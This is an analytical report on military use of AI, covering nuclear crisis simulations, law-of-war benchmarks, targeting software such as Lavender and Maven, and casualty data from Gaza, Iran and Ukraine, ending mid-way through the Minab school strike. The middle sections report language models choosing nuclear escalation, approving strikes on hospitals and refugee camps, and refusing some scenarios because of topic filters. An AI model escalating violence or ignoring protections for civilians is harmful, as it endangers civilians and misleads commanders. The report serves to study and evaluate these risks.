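A little arithmetic shows when advice would help. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the person is right alone, *a* the share in which the adviser is right, and *r* the share of disagreements in which the person gives way. Giving way helps when the person is wrong and the adviser right, and hurts when it is the other way round. If their mistakes are independent, and the person gives way equally often in both cases, the result is:

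**final accuracy = *p* + *r* × (*a* − *p*)**

Whether deferring to an adviser helps depends on how accurate the adviser is. A person who is right 72% of the time and gives way in 58% of disagreements, roughly like the university participants, would be right about 82% of the time with an adviser that is 90% accurate. With one that guessed at random, their accuracy would fall to about 59%. The gain from the better adviser would be smaller if the person and the software tended to misread the same blurred pictures.

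This makes the software's accuracy where an army uses it at least as important as the psychology of its users. Image-recognition programs often do much worse in conditions unlike those in their training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. Even varied training data may not be enough. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon until it passes trials in temperate Europe, it may become less accurate in tropical terrain that was in its original training data. The user may not notice, because the program gives no clear reason for its answers.

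Simmons-Edler and colleagues base their argument on known weaknesses of such programs and present no measurements of military ones. The argument is a good reason to retest a system in each new setting, but a commander can't tell from it whether accuracy would drop by two percentage points or forty.

Some results from the US military are more favourable, but they concern speed and staffing. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. The Pentagon has reported that in an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, object that saving time doesn't make the information more accurate.

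### Language models in simulated crises

Armies also want language models to draft plans and compare options, so researchers have put them in charge of imaginary states. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues let five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, choose among actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

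In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 nuclear crisis games as leaders of rival superpowers. The models played against each other, and each played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

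The models used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in most of their games: Claude in 86%, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more violent one. In about 650 decisions, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

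GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games and lost all of them, but in games with a fixed end it used nuclear weapons every time and won most. Payne notes that each deadline came with its own story, so the story may explain part of the difference.

Two studies from August 2026 show how much such results depend on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on written scenarios. It was produced by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which builds planning software for the Pentagon. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in between 8% and 22%, depending on the model.

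The game in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) produced far more nuclear attacks. Nine models each advised a fictional country on the last move of a contest over resources. Their country had nuclear weapons, the opponent had none, and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions included the leaders' expectation that they would win, but nothing about civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when its country was certain to win without a launch.

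GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice advice in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | Final move, where a launch guarantees victory | 93–100% of runs |

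The rows aren't directly comparable, because a long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, GPT-5.2's choices depended on what the situation rewarded, and the figures vary too widely for any one of them to represent its general readiness to start a nuclear war.

When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Touchent found that this difference came mainly from the language in which the model reasoned, not the language of the question. Several other models nearly always launched in every language.

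Models can also answer the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once cannot know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice.

The models also recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. The gap may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines, which some of the answers referred to, rather than bias.

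None of these three studies gave the same tasks to human players, so they can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people. But Payne, like Jensen and colleagues, cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. All this evidence is mainly about whether AI advice might start or widen a war, and has little to do with whether a targeting system can tell a family home from a command post.

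### Do models follow the law of war?

Other tests more closely resemble targeting decisions. Drinkall (2025), at Oxford, ran 90 simulated air conflicts for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each conflict, one model ran six imaginary countries, which picked up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The options included strikes on military sites, on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as power stations, and on five targets that Drinkall classed as civilian: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

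At least one strike on a civilian target occurred in 17% of runs with Gemini, about a third with GPT-4o and 67% with Llama. This is a serious failure, because attacking a refugee camp or hospital that has no military use violates the principle of distinction. But the strikes were a small share of all actions. Llama averaged 3.5 per run, out of as many as 252 actions by the six countries together, or a little over 1%. An army that acts on thousands of suggestions still couldn't dismiss that rate.

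As the conflicts went on, the models chose more harmful targets. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty value, taken from the average of three real attacks. The mean value of the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values are useful for comparing models but are not forecasts of deaths. The models chose from a menu that listed unlawful attacks by name, and they did not observe real locations or estimate how many people were in a building.

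Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested more recent models on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Each model had to recommend a course of action in situations that involved human shields, cultural sites, protected buildings close to military targets and similar problems. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and a panel of AI models used them to mark the answers. The main score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plan respected:

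| Model | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model violated about one legal constraint in twelve. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The large commercial models erred mainly on fine judgments of proportionality, while the small ones sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects hospitals. Models that identified a legal constraint usually followed it, so most violations seem to come from failing to identify the rule. Models committed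 fewer violations when they reasoned at length before answering.

The last three models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop, which would matter to a unit without a reliable connection. Engineers often compress such models further by storing their numbers less precisely. This made them much worse at respecting the constraints, and under the strongest compression, Llama 3.2 3B respected only 7.5% of them. These results don't carry over to the image-recognition programs in most drones.

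The commercial models refused to answer scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues conclude that the refusals reflect filters for sensitive topics, so a refusal was not a sign of legal judgment.

The scoring is weakened by the fact that three of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also judged the answers. Checklists limited their discretion, but two of them took the top two places and the third ranked first among the large open models. The test was also not given to military lawyers for comparison on the same 136 scenarios. A score of 92% is alarming if experienced officers would respect 99% of the constraints, but rather good if they would respect 85% under time pressure.

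Scores like these also go out of date quickly. The most advanced models in the law-of-war tests date from the beginning of 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The models that Drinkall tested were already a generation or more behind those in *WARBENCH*, though the two tests differ too much to measure progress by comparing them. Newer models may well make fewer legal mistakes, but that wouldn't show that the people using them also make fewer.

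### Why developers' safety tests leave out targeting

The companies that build frontier models test them for safety before release, but those tests do not cover targeting. Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a law professor, write that this is because the companies largely regulate themselves and have concentrated on catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. New laws then tend to cover the same risks. An Illinois bill, for instance, requires companies to evaluate "catastrophic risks", a category that has historically excluded software that helps an army choose its targets.

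Another obstacle is that developers usually test a model by giving it a fixed set of questions and marking the answers. But a targeting mistake can also come from an old database entry, a screen that hides the evidence, an officer with 20 seconds to spare or a commander who wants more targets. Shoker and Dorsey therefore argue for testing the model, data, screens, operators and orders together, at the speed of a real operation. A model might do well on *WARBENCH* and still contribute to an unlawful strike if the officer using it has no time to read its warning.

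A developer would struggle to run that test alone because it doesn't control the army's data or procedures, and Anthropic can't see what military users ask once they have installed Claude. The armed forces could run it, and the Pentagon has had a body with relevant expertise, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to the Pentagon's annual report, which Shoker and Dorsey cite, the centre's staff fell from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

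## What casualty data from recent wars show

In each of the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, at least one army has reportedly used AI to choose or attack targets while monitors counted the dead. The counts for Gaza are surprisingly good. The evidence about what the software did is much weaker, because it comes mostly from anonymous officers, official statements and company demonstrations.

### Gaza: lists of people and buildings

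The best-known account of Israel's targeting software, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, the army reportedly relied almost completely on the system, which marked as many as 37,000 people.

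Human Rights Watch (2024) pieced together how four tools work from media reports, military statements, interviews and data that the army had posted online, apparently by mistake:

- Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person becomes a target.
- The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack.
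- Where's Daddy? tracks phones and alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.
- An evacuation monitor uses phone locations to estimate how many people have left each of 620 blocks of territory.

Lavender and the Gospel help find and identify targets, and Where's Daddy? helps time the strike. The evacuation monitor informs the decision whether to approve the strike.

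In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gave a presentation about a tool that Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or something built on the same technology. The program starts with people the army already suspects, finds features they share and searches the rest of the population for those features. It has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from. Judging by a book by the unit's commander, the features might include belonging to a chat group with a suspect or changing phones repeatedly, which people fleeing bombing may also do.

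The evacuation monitor tracks phones through masts, which give only an approximate location. Israel had also cut Gaza's power lines, so many people couldn't charge their phones, and a block full of families could look empty.

Lavender was reportedly right about 90% of the time, a figure that Fortune (2024) could not verify. If the figure refers to the list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them did not belong to an armed group. It almost certainly does not refer to everyone the program assessed, because wrongly marking 10% of Gaza's roughly half a million adult men would have produced about 50,000 names, more than the whole list. It is also unclear what counted as a mistake, since an army that defines membership broadly would count fewer mistakes.

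Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). In an interview quoted by Common Dreams, one officer said the most common mistake occurred when a suspect had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home with his family. The 20-second check would miss this mistake.

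The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. IDF rules require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

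The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which an Israeli officer described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". But the reply mostly sets out what the rules require, while the anonymous officers described what people did, so both accounts may be partly true. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to Israeli systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used any of the four tools.

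Lavender's error rate may also matter less than the number of bystanders the army was willing to kill. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the army allowed officers to kill up to 20 civilians when attacking one junior operative and more than 100 when attacking a senior commander. The IDF says it doesn't carry out strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

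An invented example shows how much the limit matters. Suppose each strike on a home kills five bystanders, and 10% of the targets are civilians whom the software marked by mistake. Then 100 strikes would kill 500 bystanders and ten wrongly marked men, or 510 civilians in all. Flawless software would lower the toll only to 500 if the army still made 100 strikes. Stricter rules that cut the average to two bystanders per strike would lower it to 210, even with the same error rate.

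### How many people died in Gaza

Gaza's health ministry recorded about 49,090 violent deaths between 7 October 2023 and 5 January 2025. Two estimates made by different methods suggest that this figure was too low, although critics suspected the ministry of inflating it because Hamas governs Gaza.

Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, describe a survey of 2,000 households. Interviewers asked one adult in each household to list everyone who had lived there on the day before the war and say what had happened to each person. They excluded relatives from other households to avoid counting the same death twice. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match Gaza's population, Spagat and colleagues estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The Gaza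 Health Ministry's figure was 35% lower.

Fighting kept the interviewers out of northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, so they questioned people who had fled those places. The estimate assumes that those who stayed died at a similar rate. If they died at a higher rate, the true toll is higher than the estimate. The survey also couldn't include households in which nobody survived.

Researchers at LSHTM, a London university specialising in public health, made an earlier estimate by comparing three lists of the dead: hospital records, an online survey by the ministry and obituaries on social media. The overlap between lists indicates how many deaths are missing from all of them. If a hospital list has 100 names, an obituary list has 50 and 25 names appear on both, the hospitals recorded half of the people in the obituaries, so they probably recorded about half of all the dead. That would put the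 total near 200. This works only if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on another, so the researchers tried several statistical models to allow for such links. Spagat and colleagues note that two of the three lists came from the ministry, which makes the estimate less independent than their own.

| Count | Period | Who is included | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | 7 October 2023 to 5 January 2025 | Everyone who died violently | 49,090 |
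| Spagat and colleagues | 7 October 2023 to 5 January 2025 | Everyone who died violently | 75,200 |
| LSHTM | 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024 | Everyone who died of injuries | 64,260 |

*Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews other research that also found no evidence that the ministry systematically exaggerated its figures. According to Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims*, a senior Israeli officer reportedly called the figures broadly accurate, though the army later said this did not reflect official data.

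All three counts include fighters. Spagat and colleagues estimate that women, children and people over 64 made up 56% of violent deaths, or about 42,200 people. Very few of them are likely to have been fighters, so this is a rough minimum for civilian deaths. The main dispute is over how many of the other 32,900 dead, men aged 18 to 64, were civilians.

Israel's own records give one answer. +972 Magazine and its partners obtained figures from a military intelligence database that listed about 8,900 fighters as certainly or probably dead in May 2025. The ministry's total was then 53,000, so about 83% of the dead would have been civilians. Israeli leaders have given much higher numbers of dead fighters, and the civilian share depends heavily on which number is right:

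| Fighters killed | Total deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 8,900, from the intelligence database (May 2025) | 53,000, from the ministry | 83% |
| 20,000, from Israel's chief of staff (January 2025) | 49,090, from the ministry | 59% |
| 20,000, from Israel's chief of staff (January 2025) | 75,200, from the survey | 73% |

The database probably omits some fighters because it covers only people whom the army could identify by name. But intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the higher numbers came from field commanders who often reported dead civilians as fighters. The army first gave the reporters a statement that did not dispute the figures, then called them incorrect three weeks later without explaining why. If 20,000 fighters had died, they would make up about 61% of the men aged 18 to 64 in the survey's estimate of deaths, which is high but not impossible. Most of the dead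 are civilians in every row of the table.

The civilian share was apparently even higher later in the war. Data from the conflict monitor ACLED imply that civilians were about 15 of every 16 people Israel killed in the six months from March 2025, according to The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025).

### Gaza's earlier wars

Israel's earlier wars in Gaza allow a rough comparison with the one that began in 2023. *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios* (Ayoub, Chemaitelly and Abu-Raddad, 2024) uses the age and sex of the dead to estimate how many were fighters. It assumes that all civilians face the same risk, whatever their age or sex, and counts the surplus of dead men as fighters. By this method, fighters made up 62% of the dead in 2008–2009, 51% in 2014 and 13% in the first weeks of the 2023 war. If civilian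 men were more exposed than women, for example because they went out to find food, the method counts some of them as fighters and understates the civilian share.

AI may not explain the fall from 51% to 13%. According to the Unit 8200 presentation, the army first used its tool for finding suspects in Gaza in 2021, the year of a short war in May. That war killed too few people for the model to give a reliable result, but in the raw figures, women and girls made up 15% of the dead in 2008–2009, 22% in 2014, 25% in 2021 and 43% in October 2023.

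The big change therefore came two years after the tool arrived. This fits the view that looser rules on civilian deaths mattered more than the software. The evidence is weak because the 2021 data cover only 233 deaths, nobody outside the army knows how much it used the tool that year, and it may have used AI far more widely in 2023.

Ayoub and colleagues attribute the trend to a shift in Israel's rules of engagement and do not examine AI. They also conclude that civilians were the "primary focus" of the 2023 war, a label based on a threshold they set themselves. Death rates alone can't establish what an army intended. Israel says it attacks only military targets and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields.

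### Iran: 1,000 targets in a day

The United States has spoken more openly about its use of AI in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, RTÉ reports.

The main system was the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, its image-recognition programs search live video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. People check these labels and decide whether to strike. They can use Maven to select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects. Anthropic's Claude appears to let analysts question the system in ordinary language and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

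Press reports describe a larger role for the system, which suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and an order of priority, according to The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian. It also reportedly recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If so, the tests of whether models follow the law of war are directly relevant, though it is unclear from the report which model made the legal assessments.

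US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The United States and Israel together claimed 4,000 in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State, according to Hehir (2026) in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

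CSIS describes the first day's strikes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it calculated the figure. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready, and armies usually prepare much of the first day's target list before a war starts. If the system suggested only "hundreds" of targets, people may have chosen many of the others. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that the public has misunderstood AI's role in these strikes, and that this has distracted from how much deliberation armies are giving up for speed.

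The casualty figures are much poorer than those for Gaza. On 26 March, Batt wrote in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* (2026) that more than 1,000 civilians had died, but did not explain who had made the estimate or how. Klare writes that a single US strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, which would be about a sixth of that total.

Dividing the deaths by the number of targets would not give a reliable rate. Batt's figure combines American and Israeli strikes, while the White House total covers only American strikes and runs almost two weeks longer. One strike caused so many of the deaths that the rate would look very different without it.

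Batt, a lawyer at the Tech Justice Law Project, accuses the United States of committing war crimes in Iran by approving AI-generated targets in bulk without properly reviewing the danger to civilians. The White House says that every target was a legitimate military one, and the US military says that humans make the final decisions. Batt quotes nobody who approved targets in Iran and relies partly on reports from Gaza to describe hasty reviews. The White House's assurance isn't strong evidence either. Klare notes that the New York Times and other media reported that civilian facilities were destroyed.

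### Ukraine: piloted and AI-guided drones

The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine count only the casualties they can verify, so their totals are minimums. They verified 293 civilian deaths and 1,990 injuries in June 2026, the worst month for civilians since April 2022, according to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026).

Drones account for a growing share of civilian deaths in Ukraine. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians between February 2022 and April 2025, or about ten a month. In March 2026 alone they killed 66 of the 211 civilians whose deaths the UN recorded, according to RBC-Ukraine's *UN names deadliest weapon for civilians in Ukraine* (2026). Long-range missiles and drones cause much of the harm in cities. In May 2026 they accounted for 45% of all civilian casualties, according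 to UN News (2026).

None of this shows that AI caused the deaths. A person steers a typical short-range drone by watching its camera feed. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* describes UN findings that operators deliberately attacked people who were driving, cycling or walking outdoors. These operators had not mistaken civilians for soldiers, so better identification would not have saved the victims.

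Gault (2026) writes in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that AI-powered Russian drones are deciding which people to kill, and links to an August investigation by the New York Times. Castellanos-Jankiewicz attributes three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia to such drones, far fewer than the 293 deaths in June alone. The true number of deaths from these drones may be higher, because the UN figures group drones by range and not by whether a person or a program was steering, and people on the ground usually can't tell.

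The number of drone attacks has also grown, from 364 worldwide in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, many of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to Global Peace Index figures cited in Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace*. Civilian deaths from drones could therefore have risen sharply without any change in how the drones find their targets. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN monitors, does not mention AI when she attributes the rise in 2026 to long-range missiles and drones, and to short-range drones and glide bombs near the front, as quoted in The Star's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026).

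Most of these figures concern Russian attacks. Up to April 2025, 89% of the casualties the UN recorded from short-range drones occurred in territory Ukraine controlled. Russian authorities say Ukrainian drones have also caused civilian casualties, including in attacks on Moscow.

### Precision weapons before AI

Supporters of precision-guided weapons also promised that these weapons would spare civilians. But about half the incidents in CNA's studies resulted from mistaken identity, which greater accuracy could not prevent.

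The US-led coalition against Islamic State relied heavily on guided bombs and still killed thousands of civilians. Airwars investigates reports of civilian deaths one incident at a time, using local news, social media and official statements. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* recorded at least 1,470 civilians killed by the coalition in Iraq in March 2017, during the battle for Mosul. In the four-month battle for Raqqa, in Syria, it recorded 2,556 civilian deaths, including 956 in strikes that other forces may have carried out. Guided bombs didn't cause all these deaths, since the coalition also fired 30,000 artillery rounds into Raqqa.

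More than 70% of the cases of civilian harm that the US military investigated had come from Airwars, an outside monitor. Without such monitors, a study of official data would probably have missed many of the deaths and overestimated how much precision weapons protected civilians.

Using the same method for both campaigns, Airwars recorded at least 5,139 civilians killed in Gaza in the first 25 days of the 2023 war, more than three times the toll in the worst month of the Mosul campaign. It counted more than 500 strikes that killed civilians in Gaza, compared with 85 in the Mosul month, but the typical strike was not much deadlier. At least ten people died in more than a third of the incidents in Gaza and in just under a third of those in Mosul. Small incidents in Mosul may have gone unrecorded, because far less information about the victims became public.

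The pace of bombing differed in the same way. Israel reported dropping 6,000 bombs in the first week, or more than 850 a day, while the coalition's highest known total for a single day in Raqqa was 500. This resembles the worked example in which the toll rises because an army attacks more often, but Airwars does not establish how many of Israel's targets came from software. Batt repeats a calculation that Israel hit two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. The army could have kept that up only in short bursts, because it would mean 2,880 targets a day, more than three times the daily number of bombs Israel reported dropping in the first week.

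A strike can be precise and still kill many civilians. In the first month of the war, the Israeli military published more than 600 videos of its air strikes to demonstrate their precision. Airwars matched some of the videos to 17 incidents that killed at least 448 civilians, including at least 204 children.

### What else could explain the deaths

More than nine in ten of the women and children in the Airwars data on Gaza died in residential buildings. When civilians died with relatives, an average of at least 15 family members died. Using Where's Daddy? to attack suspects at home would produce this pattern, but so would heavy bombing of apartment blocks, however targets were chosen. The IDF rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

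Bomb size makes the pattern even harder to interpret. A large bomb on an apartment building kills more neighbours than a small one, whether an analyst or a program chose the building. The IDF says most munitions in its strikes were precision-guided, but guidance does not make an explosion smaller. Airwars notes that Israel has not released reliable data on the weapons it used.

Casualties also depend on where people live, so a lower toll per strike in Iran than in Gaza would not show that Maven is safer than Lavender. Gaza had about 2.2 million residents in a small, densely built territory, and at least 80% of them had to leave their homes during the war, many for crowded shelters and tent camps. Israel says that Hamas places fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. In Iran, the United States could attack air defences, command posts and factories across a much larger country.

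In Iran, the rules of engagement may have changed along with the software. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reports that Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement".

Armies and monitors also disagree about who is a civilian. The IDF considers any identified member of an organised armed group a lawful target, even when he is not fighting. According to +972 Magazine, Israel has also treated Hamas mayors and government ministers as legitimate targets, which the magazine calls a violation of international law. An army could therefore record a strike on a mayor's house as correct while a monitor records it as an attack on a civilian. Airwars warns against using the number of women and children killed as a count of all civilian deaths, because that treats every man as a fighter.

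None of these counts separates strikes that involved AI from strikes that did not. Outside researchers would need the armies' help to separate them, and the armies may not have the information. Hehir writes that when journalists and others pressed the Pentagon about civilian deaths in 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly involved AI, it replied that it could not determine whether AI was involved.

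## What investigations of single strikes have found

Investigators can sometimes find out what part AI played in a single strike by examining the wreckage or questioning those who chose the target.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded near people running for shelter and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls it the first reported use of a lethal autonomous weapon against civilians.

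The New York Times investigated the attack and published its findings in August. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of the fatal drone and of others like it. They think the attack worked as follows:

1. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station.
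2. On the way, the drone could use stored images of the terrain to stay on course.
3. Near the station, its software looked for objects of a type it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks, and chose one to hit.

Both armies already use image recognition on a large scale to lock a drone on to a target that a person has chosen, in the last seconds of an attack. In Zaporizhzhia, the software apparently chose the target itself.

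The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group sent out radio signals. They contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. A simpler drone that flies a fixed route might also have no antenna, so the code is the best evidence that software chose the target. Ukrainian officials said that the computer was unencrypted and that experts could see from the code which targets the drone was built to attack.

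That evidence comes from one side in the war. Officials showed the reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building, and Moffett writes that it miscalculated its flight path. The immediate cause therefore seems to have been a flying error rather than the software mistaking someone for a propane tank. But people had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up a propane tank there, which might have killed more people.

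Much the same thing can happen without AI, because a pilot steering by video can also fly a drone into a building. In August a Russian drone killed three people, including an eight-year-old boy, and injured six at a petrol station in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Neither ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026) nor the station's owner, Ukrnafta, mentions AI.

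A pilot, however, might have seen people running and turned away. How much protection that offers depends on the pilot, and the UN has found that some Russian operators attacked civilians on purpose. Autonomy may also have helped the drones get through, because they had no radio link for a defender to jam. The published findings don't establish whether jamming would have brought down a piloted drone before it reached the station. If it would have, the three people died because of the AI, even though it didn't misidentify anyone.

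### The test near Bakhmut

In the earlier Ukrainian test, around the middle of 2024, ten autonomous drones reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. New Scientist made the test public on 10 June 2026, and two months later Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed.

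The operators launched the drones towards the front and then switched them to what the maker called "Terminator Mode". The software then searched a defined area and attacked what it found, according to craigssmith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. Nobody could watch or intervene. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes the drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, as telling New Scientist, "Everything it sees will be killed." He said the company had not repeated the trial.

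This is much weaker evidence than the wreckage and code from Zaporizhzhia. It rests mainly on the account of one man, Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology and has an interest in making it sound formidable. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* adds that he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Because the drones sent back no video, someone must have learned of the deaths another way, perhaps by inspecting the area afterwards.

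No civilian is known to have died in the test, but it shows how little the software did to protect anyone. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the drones did not distinguish soldiers from other people, and civilians' safety depended entirely on whether the person who drew the area's boundary was right that no civilians were inside. Nobody would have been there to notice a resident coming out of a cellar or a soldier trying to surrender.

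Older weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers either. An artillery barrage kills whoever is in the area, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. But a drone that searches for targets can go after a person whom a shell would have missed. It may also find civilians more easily than soldiers. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Civilians don't usually wear camouflage or hide from drones as well as soldiers do, so a weapon that attacks everything it detects could be more dangerous to them than to an army.

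### The school in Minab

The best-documented case from the war in Iran involves decision support. At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to AP (2026), it was the deadliest reported strike of the war. The school stood on the same block as naval buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security explains that those buildings were lawful targets.

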